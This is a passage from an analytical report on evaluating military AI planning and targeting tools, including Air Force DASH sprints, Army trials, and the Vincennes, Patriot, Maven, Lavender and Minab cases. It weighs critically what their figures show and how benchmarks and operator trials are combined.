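| Time the software took | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds |
| Time a crew took | Not given | About 16 minutes |
| Number of options | Software produced 30 times more than crews | Software produced 10, crews 3 |
| Quality | Accuracy "on par" with crews | Some options not completely viable |

The two counts of options do not match, since ten is only 3.3 times three. The official account adds that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Claude's figure for the software, ten options every eight seconds, is roughly consistent with that, at 4,500 an hour. The discrepancy is in the crews' output, because three options every 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times as many. The official ratio may be an average over all the tools, or one account's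 figures may be for single weapon-target matches and the other's for complete plans.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from Claude's numbers that the software produced options 400 times faster than people. This excludes the time someone needs to check them. If an officer spent a minute on each of the ten options, the total time would rise from eight seconds to about ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the crew's three. The rate of producing options would then be about five times the crew's, which would still be a useful gain.

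Claude's example of a bad option was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. The software seems to have left the weather out of its calculation rather than invented anything, though The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. Claude said that two weeks had not been long enough to build in all the checks, and expected later tools to account for factors such as the weather.

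His criticism and the claim that the software was as accurate as the crews could both be true if the crews also proposed some options that would not have worked. Neither account gives the crews' error rate. The official account reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm "would have raised" its valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. With 300 options per problem, 90 would be invalid at the lower rate and fewer than 30 at the higher one.

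No crew could read 300 options in a few minutes, so it would have to rely on the software to rank them. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Colonel John Ohlund, who now directs the cross-functional team, describes a similar arrangement in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person "on the loop" makes the final decisions. For a system used that way, the quality of the first few options matters much more than the average quality of all 300.

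Another approach is to limit the software to narrow tasks. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can check AI on such tasks because they still have a good idea of what the answer should look like.

### September 2025: building courses of action

In the third sprint, six companies and a military team built tools to generate complete courses of action for US, Canadian and British operators. Some of the problems were routine for an air force, such as planning a strike or rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base. Others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel as it drifted. The operators included officers and enlisted personnel, with both junior and senior levels of experience. (SIGNAL Media dates this sprint to December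 and the second to September, but official photographs show the two events on 24 September and 29 July.)

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent of those that people produced. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than one. Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster", which understates the difference, because a 90 per cent cut from 19 minutes would still leave almost two minutes.

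Henley's account and Ohlund's interviews do not give the number of trials, the number of options scored or the scoring method. They also omit who the evaluators were, whether they knew which options came from software, and how often they agreed. The criterion leaves room for judgement, because an evaluator might fail a crew's plan either because it would not work or because the crew had been too rushed to write down the refuelling arrangements.

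A small sample would be unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the evaluators had scored only 25 of the crews' options and passed 12, the crews' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 68 per cent, still far below 97. The conditions of the comparison are a bigger problem, and Ohlund described most of them himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*.

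The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for the crews in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results favours the software even if all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85 per cent, and evaluators scored 30 options from each, there would be a 29 per cent chance that at least one tool would score at least 97 per cent, or 29 right. The other tools' scores would show how much of the result came from selection, but the Air Force has not released them or named the companies.

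The winning company had also prepared the data carefully. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The company put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The operators had to remember what they had read, and often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. A real force could also prepare its data in advance, so the advantage is genuine, but only if skilled people have time to do this before the crisis.

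Many of the operators were working outside their specialties. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. The operators normally use classified networks with real performance data, but here they had unclassified approximations. They had only an hour for the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress, which did not affect the software.

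Ohlund's reason for these conditions, a fair one, was that the Air Force wants to connect operations across air, space and other domains, where crews will meet unfamiliar problems. The 48 per cent therefore comes from crews handling new kinds of problems in a hurry, and crews doing the work they trained for might score much higher.

The sprint did not fully test the weakness Claude had described either. The simulation could not properly model weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could do well in the sprint and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

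Ohlund also said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. A tool can score very well on one step and the whole plan can still be likely to contain errors. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, about two plans in three would be free of errors (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67).

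He added that his team "didn't observe hallucinations during the experiment". By the 3/n rule, finding none in 100 options would still be compatible with a hallucination rate of up to 3 per cent, and readers can't calculate the bound for this experiment without the number of options. The result also depends on how thoroughly the organisers checked, since an invented fuel figure is easy to miss in a plausible plan.

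With these reservations, the result shows that a well-prepared tool can make better use of an unfamiliar briefing than people under pressure, but not that the tool plans better than a crew that knows its job.

### Crews with software and crews without it

Reports of the sprints often conflate two comparisons: software against a crew, and a crew with software against the same crew without it. An air force that intends to keep people in charge mainly needs the second comparison, but most published figures are for the first.

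| Sprint | Software against crew | Crew with software against crew alone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Three times as many valid solutions, similar errors | Average decision time fell seven-fold |
| July 2025 | Faster, with more options and similar accuracy | Compared, but no separate figures published |
| September 2025 | Best tool 97% valid, crews 48% | No figures published |

The September results do not include the share of crews' plans that were valid when they used the best tool, which could be higher or lower than 97 per cent. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave crews a starting point to build on. This suggests that crews edited the plans, and an evaluator would have to score the edited versions to find out whether the edits improved them.

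Nguyen also said she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools as she used them. Her account is useful evidence about whether crews will accept such software, but not about how well they judge its advice.

Plan quality should also be considered together with speed. The crews' 48 per cent was for plans that took about 19 minutes, and they might have done better with 40 minutes. If the software produces its options in under a minute, a crew that uses it has about 18 minutes left to check and improve them. The most informative test would give crews with and without the software 19 minutes each and compare their final plans.

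### The larger experiment of May 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions from the earlier sprints in a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley describes how one tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the capabilities that could do it, and a third added the supporting forces to make a course of action. Six companies and a military team built the tools. Space Force members worked in the crews for the first time, and four allied nations observed.

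Each simulation used tools from three teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). An orchestrator, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory, passed data between them. Linking the tools makes the experiment more realistic, because a mistake by the first can affect the other two. If the first tool misidentifies a ship, the second may choose a suitable weapon for the wrong target. An overall score for the final plan would not show which tool made the mistake, so evaluators would have to score each stage separately as well.

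Operators also saw the same interface whichever company's software was running, which made the software easier to compare than in the first sprint, where each tool had its own display. None of the sprints appears to have tested the same software behind several interfaces, which would show how much the display contributes to a crew's performance. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, is cited in support of the view that integrated tools work much better than isolated ones, but no published figures compare the two.

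The operators also served as "expert evaluators", looking for flaws in the software's reasoning and reporting them to developers sitting directly behind them. This is a good way to improve a tool quickly but less suitable for measuring how good it is, because operators who helped design the tool may judge it more harshly or more leniently than a crew that has never seen it. Frost reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of courses of action in the second week. By then the developers had improved the tools and the operators had learned to use them, so either could explain the increase.

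Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, gave the only figures on crew performance. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and with the tool it completed five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. This is one team's estimate, and the team again did the unaided work first.

In July Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way, and that "initial trends" showed much faster decisions. He said this validated AI's potential to give commanders many more viable options. Since then, the Air Force does not appear to have published a score for the quality of those options or any measurements of workload.

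### The sprint of July 2026

The next sprint followed two months later. A member of the Space Force led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, and teams built modular tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that the Air Force announced the results on 8 September.

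This time the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a comparison of crews with and without the companies' tools. It says that software measured both the baseline runs and the runs with the tools, and showed the results to operators and developers as they worked. The metrics concerned how the crews carried out the process. They could show, for example, that a crew had decided sooner, but somebody would still have to judge whether the decision was good. Showing people their results during the test may also lead them to focus on improving the measured results.

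The 711th Human Performance Wing analysed data on the operators' workload. Frost concluded that a well-designed team of people and machines "can effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". This claim comes without workload scores, so readers cannot tell how large the reduction was, which tools produced it or whether the operators used the spare capacity to check the advice.

She also said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in air and space. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the tools help, because both groups could find the work equally hard with or without the software.

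Ohlund wants later experiments to use more ambiguous problems, where crews have to weigh trade-offs and there is no perfect answer. These would be closer to the decisions commanders face in war, but harder to score, because experts may disagree about which risks are worth taking. The Air Force would then need to publish more about its evaluators than it has so far.

### Trials by the US Army and Britain

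*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a small US Army comparison that was closer to staff work. At the Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out a mission analysis as a traditional staff, while two others did it with AI agents built on Palantir's Vantage platform. Each agent specialised in one part of the work, such as intelligence preparation or the final brief.

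This experiment tests the ambitious idea that software could replace most of a planning staff. But with only one staff of each kind, the result could depend heavily on the particular students. Staff size and AI use also changed together. Adding a two-student staff without AI and a 14-student staff with it would show what the agents contribute, and whether a full staff that uses them does even better.

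Field experience with AI has been mixed, even within one brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Three members of the brigade's staff wrote for the Modern War Institute about using AI in a large training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. After the staff discussed a plan, a tool turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order within 30 minutes. The staff produced three complete orders, each in roughly 23 hours. However, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are not good at developing courses of action.

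These accounts are compatible because people worked out the plan in the exercise and the software wrote it up in the correct format, whereas Bell was talking about software that works out the plan. The Air Force's 97 per cent need not contradict his view either. Companies built the sprint tools specifically for the task, and the tools took account of routes, fuel and timing. A general language model could do much worse at the same job. Neither account from the brigade is a controlled comparison, so they cannot show how much time AI saved or how the plans would have differed without it.

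The U.S. Army is also developing COA-GPT, a specialised planning tool, and took it to its Project Convergence exercise in California in July 2026. The aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

Trials are also harder to interpret when people can choose how much to use a tool. An article in War on the Rocks about an operational planning team, a temporary group of staff officers who work on a specific problem, suggests that some members got better results with an AI tool because they persisted with it. Getting good answers early may also have encouraged them to continue. Either way, a study that counted only regular users would exaggerate the benefit to the whole team.

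Britain supplied operators for the Air Force's third sprint but does not appear to have published a comparable trial of its own with battle-management crews. In the closest trial, in October 2025, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, worked with the American research agency DARPA to study how military medics use AI in triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. The work, at Colchester and Brize Norton, also explored whether matching an AI to a person's way of making decisions affects their willingness to delegate to it. Battle managers could face a similar choice about delegating, since a commander who accepts heavy risks may prefer a tool that recommends similarly risky options.

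## Evidence from systems used in military operations

Records of real operations show how people use a system when lives depend on it, with the orders, staff and equipment they have. The records can reveal problems that test designers did not think to include, such as an outdated entry in a target database.

Evidence from military operations has no comparison group, because nobody fights the same battle twice, once with the system and once without it. Armed forces keep most of the data secret, and accounts of the same event may conflict on basic facts. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters. An operator who rejects a bad recommendation does not prompt an investigation, so accident reports can show how people and systems fail together, but not how often.

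### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its sensor data, so he could compare what the crew believed with what their equipment had shown.

According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily along its assigned route. Its transponder sent a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use. But crew members reported a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and later reported that the aircraft was descending. An operator probably picked up the military code from another aircraft at the airport the flight had just left, because he had not moved his equipment's search area to follow the airliner. The captain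 decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

The investigation indicates that Aegis supplied data that fitted an airliner but did not label the aircraft as one or advise the captain to hold fire. Kahn and colleagues describe the incident as a case in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of a civilian airliner, but the system gave the crew no correct identification or recommendation to reject. Algorithm aversion is therefore a poor description of the error. Fogarty thought that crew members, once convinced they faced an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which he called "scenario fulfillment".

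The display made that easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read small digits on another screen and compare them with earlier readings. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking for a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Fogarty recommended research on stress among such crews, and the Navy's later display experiments addressed both problems.

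The procedure was also weak because crew members passed the mistaken reports to one another by voice, and nobody had to check them against the screen before the captain relied on them. The captain acknowledged one officer's warning that the aircraft might be commercial, but it did not change the outcome.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The Sides is the closest thing to a comparison group in this case. Its captain's judgement was correct, so a competent officer could reach the right conclusion at the time, although the Sides was not in a gun battle and its captain did not have to decide whether to fire.

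### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it twice misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

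A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world and not just those Iraq might have had. The aircraft's transponder had probably failed, so it did not identify itself as friendly. The battery was working alone without its full communications equipment, which made it harder to get a second opinion.

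The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, a crew that waits may be killed if the missile is real. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks.

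Given those numbers, a system that correctly classified 9,999 of every 10,000 friendly flights and detected all nine missiles would still raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false (4.1 out of 13.1). The real risk was greater, because several batteries could track the same flight. A crew told only that the system is 99.99 per cent accurate would trust its alarms far too much.

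The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, and said this would require changes to software, displays and training. A crew with a minute to decide, no contact with other units and no transponder signal has little basis for doubt, so telling crews to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust their system's data, whereas the Patriot crews would have done better to doubt their system's classifications. A force that had studied only one of the accidents might have trained its operators to make the mistake behind the other. Both the Vincennes and Patriot crews, however, would have benefited from a quick way to check the claim they were about to act on, such as an altitude trend for the Vincennes and a call to another unit for the Patriot crews.

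### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The evidence of a system's successful use is often a figure for the time or staff it saved. The best-known example comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which adopted the Maven Smart System early and developed its methods largely through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using Maven performed comparably to the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff.

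Kahn and colleagues take this comparison from a 2024 study of the corps by Emelia Probasco of CSET, a case study rather than a controlled trial. "Comparable" refers to how efficiently the two cells could process targets. The cells worked two decades apart, on different targets and with different communications, and the older one was fighting a war. Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either cell, so the figure cannot show whether the smaller team chose its targets as well as the larger one did.

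The two staff counts may not cover the same work. The figure of 2,000 includes support staff, and the 20 people using Maven also depend on others to collect the imagery, maintain the databases and keep the software running. A fair comparison would count support staff for both cells or for neither.

Kahn and colleagues add that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. This may be the same saving as the reduction from 2,000 people to 20, which is also a factor of 100. If time and staff both fell that much, the work per target would have fallen by a factor of 10,000, a claim that would need much stronger evidence.

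Even if the real number of people were 200 instead of 20, the corps would still have cut its staff by nine-tenths. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as poor weather (Air Force Times repeats the figures). These numbers are old, and the models have probably improved since. But if they are roughly right for the period Probasco studied, the staff saving did not come from a model that recognised objects better than the corps's analysts did.

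Much of the gain may instead have come from putting the work in one place. In a video that KTVZ describes, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff had been moving detections by hand between "about eight or nine systems", much the same point he made in his testimony to Congress. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping. These accounts fit the claim that the interface matters as much as the model, at least for speed, but they do not prove it, because the corps adopted the models, the shared data and the new procedures together. A trial of Maven with its recognition models switched off would help to separate the effects of these changes.

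### Lavender and the sample of several hundred

Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza is the clearest reported case of an armed force using a human check of sampled outputs to justify relying on a system. The main account, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of them by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved wide use of the lists. The officers said that after this, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

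The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing a Washington Post report from later in 2024, Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. They interpret Lavender's use as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

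These accounts conflict on how long the reviews took, and no public records resolve the conflict. One can still ask what the sample would have established if the officers described it correctly.

If the staff checked 400 people and Lavender was right about 360 of them, its true accuracy on that list would probably be between 87 and 93 per cent. A random sample was the right way to get this estimate, which is reasonably precise. But if the same rate held for all 37,000 people, between about 2,600 and 4,800 of them would not have been militants. A larger sample would have narrowed that range but would not have reduced the number of people wrongly identified.

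The estimate also depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they looked at the same phone records and contacts that Lavender had used, they could have repeated its mistakes. A broad definition of a militant would also have raised the score. Abraham's sources said one team had trained the system partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom the sources did not consider militants. Checkers who did consider them militants would have counted them as correct identifications.

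The 90 per cent figure would apply only to lists made in the same way. If commanders wanted more targets and accepted people with lower scores, the added names would probably include a larger share of mistakes. This matters even more if Kahn and colleagues are right, because the main decision was then what level of confidence to accept. The staff would have needed a new sample at each level, and further samples over time, since people change phones and move between homes during a war.

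Most importantly, the sample measured *p*, the share of the system's recommendations that are right, but not *r*, the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is a man cannot catch the error when the system flags a male teacher or a man who shares a militant's name. To measure *r*, the army would have needed to seed a set of recommendations with known errors and test reviewers on it at their normal pace.

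The sample also did not measure who else would be in the building, and it could not show that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable, which is a legal and moral judgement. That rate may be tolerable if the next step is a week of surveillance, but it is far harder to justify if the next step is a strike on a family home.

### Speed and benefit in the war against Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a campaign against Iran that the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them.

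Accounts differ on how much the language model did. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. For an officer, investigating a point of interest is very different from only approving a target, and public accounts do not show which was more common.

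Officials claim large gains in speed. Newswav reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds and that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put technical staff on its operations floor, where they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One summarises the previous day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

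That saving is easy to believe, and the command could easily test the tool's accuracy by comparing some of its summaries with the movement records. But the teams had to deliver a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, which left little time to study how operators would handle mistakes. A quick release is easier to defend for this kind of tool than for one that lists targets, because an error in a summary of late flights will usually do less harm.

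Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, made the clearest claim that AI had saved equipment and possibly lives. He told senators in May that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's control station, and that AI tools cut this to two or three seconds by converting the intelligence to a lower classification. He said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days (Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

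A warning that arrives before the aircraft reaches a missile battery is more useful than one that arrives 20 minutes later. The number of aircraft saved is much harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the tool. Crews might have avoided some threats anyway, and some of the Iranian batteries might not have fired or might have missed. Conley's data do not appear to be public. A log of each warning, the crew's response and the threat's later behaviour would let others judge the claim.

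Officials also disagree about which tasks AI does well. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" because analysis is partly an art (Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). If he is right, people still have to decide what a detected building is used for.

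Counting strikes is a poor way to measure the benefit of these systems, because a high strike rate is weak evidence of better decisions. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. The war's continuation does not show that the software failed, since no targeting system can determine whether a war's aims are achievable.

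### Whether people can verify targets in time

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that mistakes will follow.

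Whether they are right depends on how many people check the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but several officers can review different targets at the same time. The real number of reviewers does not appear to be public. If, hypothetically, 50 officers each worked a 12-hour shift and divided the targets between them, each target would get 36 minutes of one officer's time. At 5,000 targets a day, a rate that Kane and Chaudhry say Maven has made possible, each would get about seven minutes. Neither the critics nor Cooper can settle the matter without the real staffing figure or a record of how long reviews took.

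Average time can also be misleading. Staff may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war and had months to check them. Ample time does not help if nobody uses it or if the information is out of date. Both problems appear in accounts of the war's best-known mistake.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 175, and most of the dead were children. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. The public evidence therefore consists mainly of a United Nations inquiry and anonymous officials' statements to journalists.

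The journalists' accounts agree that the US military was using outdated information. KEYT reports that the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance, and information about the school was public. But according to Semafor, reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

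Other reports suggest that the military's own systems contained warnings. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and attributes the error to poorly connected databases. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

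The two reports point to different remedies. Connecting the databases would let reviewers see a missing note, but it would not help much if they already dismiss the warnings they can see. In that case, the software could block a target from moving forward until someone records the date of a recent image, though this would slow the checking of every old entry. The right choice depends partly on how many targets carried the same alert. If only a few did, ignoring the alerts was reckless, but if thousands did, staff may have stopped noticing them.

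No published finding shows that AI caused the strike. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, and officials told reporters in March that new technology was an unlikely cause (Oman Observer). Semafor's sources also blamed people. Central Command declined to say whether AI had any role, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). O'Connor mentions over-reliance on AI among the causes given in media reports, but does not say what the AI did or who relied on it.

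The US military used Maven in the opening strikes, one of which hit a school. It is not known whether an AI model selected the site, ranked it, summarised the intelligence about it or had nothing to do with it. The officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause were describing a preliminary inquiry, and the final one could reach a different conclusion.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, published by the advocacy site Antiwar.com, the mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, not hit it accidentally while attacking the neighbouring military site. This conclusion is compatible with the reports of outdated intelligence, because forces can aim at a building deliberately while being wrong about what it is. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe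 that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* also reports that the experts cited the school strike as a possible war crime.

If the reports about the database are right, a more accurate model would not have been enough to prevent the strike, because a model can retrieve an outdated entry correctly and still present a school as a target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can make such errors faster. He wants armed forces to ask developers for features that help prevent civilian harm. One example would be an automatic comparison of each target with public maps, which The Decoder reports as a proposal.

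Lewis considers it even more important to assess the results of operations, because without this a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school at Minab. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official told KEYT that the later delay occurred because the findings needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

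## How benchmarks and human trials are combined before fielding

Armed forces try to find faults before they field a system, because an inquiry after a failed operation comes too late for the people harmed. Evaluators usually start with the cheapest methods. They use benchmarks to eliminate weak models, then expert ratings to check whether the benchmarks reward the right things, and then trials with operators to test the software and its users together. They continue to monitor the system once it is in service. The four frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced cover a similar range, from the model and its data to realistic missions.

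The main reason for this order is that it saves officers' time. Suppose a headquarters wants an assistant to draft mission analyses and has twelve candidates (all figures in this example are invented). Benchmarking takes a day of computing per candidate. Having planners rate one candidate's briefs takes 24 officer-days, and an operator trial takes 96. Running operator trials on all twelve would take 1,152 officer-days. If benchmarks reduce the field to three and ratings reduce it to one, the total is 168 officer-days.

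The saving is worthwhile only if the benchmark doesn't eliminate the best assistant. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The Oxford medical trial is a reason to take this seriously, because users of the best model did not clearly do better than users of the others. A benchmark is therefore safer for removing clearly inadequate models than for choosing between good ones.

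| Stage | Result that would stop the assistant | What the stage would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | More than one brief in 20 presents an unconfirmed report as fact | Faults the rubric does not cover, and how officers use a draft |
| Expert ratings | Planners who read the briefs alongside the packet would not use them | Whether an officer with a deadline would notice the faults |
| Operator trial | Officers do no better with the assistant than without it, or catch fewer than half of the seeded errors | Rare errors, and habits that take months to form |
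| Monitoring | Officers catch far fewer seeded errors in exercises than they did in the trial | Mistakes nobody reports, and plans nobody can score |

If planners reject briefs that scored well on the benchmark, both the benchmark and the assistant are flawed, and some of the nine discarded candidates may be worth reconsidering. The evaluators can correct the rubric and re-mark the saved briefs with little extra work.

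Several stages together catch more faults than any one of them, but fewer than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If the benchmark, the ratings and the trial each caught half of all serious faults independently, one fault in eight would get through. But all three may use the same synthetic packets. If a fifth of the faults can't appear in those packets, 30 per cent would get through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Writing new packets for the operator trial would help more than adding another round of ratings on the old ones.

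Operators should also see the assistant before the third stage, because early testing of human-machine teaming helps to avoid costly rework, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook. For example, a few officers using a mock-up could find in an afternoon that the screen hides the list of assumptions.

### The Scale AI contract of 2024

In February 2024 the Pentagon's AI office gave Scale AI a one-year contract to create a framework for testing language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) describes the plan. Defence personnel would write prompts and matching answers, and layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as they would expect from someone in the military. Scale AI would hold these sets back and use them to evaluate models. It would publish the results in model cards, short documents describing where a model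 works best and how well it performed.

Besides the benchmark, the plan included qualitative feedback from users, and officials eventually wanted models to signal when people used them outside the areas the tests had covered. The published description does not mention comparing operators' work with and without a model. The reference answers would at least have provided a human standard, which MA-Bench lacks.

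Scale AI announced that it would integrate the defence benchmarks into its own testing platform. DefenseScoop lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Scale AI's partners, so the company had business ties with the makers of models it might have to test. These ties raised a question about its independence. They do not show bias, but they are a reason to have another organisation hold the benchmark answers.

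The contract does not appear to have produced public results or a standard procedure. The Pentagon's later test manual and guidebook did not provide such a procedure either, since both left generative AI for later. CSIS later wrote that the Pentagon's detailed guidelines still lacked an active repository of benchmarks for military work. Scale AI later produced the foreign policy benchmark with CSIS, but that benchmark does not test whether models help a staff.

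### What the rules require

In the US system, instructions and manuals set requirements for test organisations, and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Most of the detail relevant to a planning assistant built on a language model is in the guidebooks, which are advisory.

| Source | Status | Bearing on the planning assistant |
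|---|---|---|
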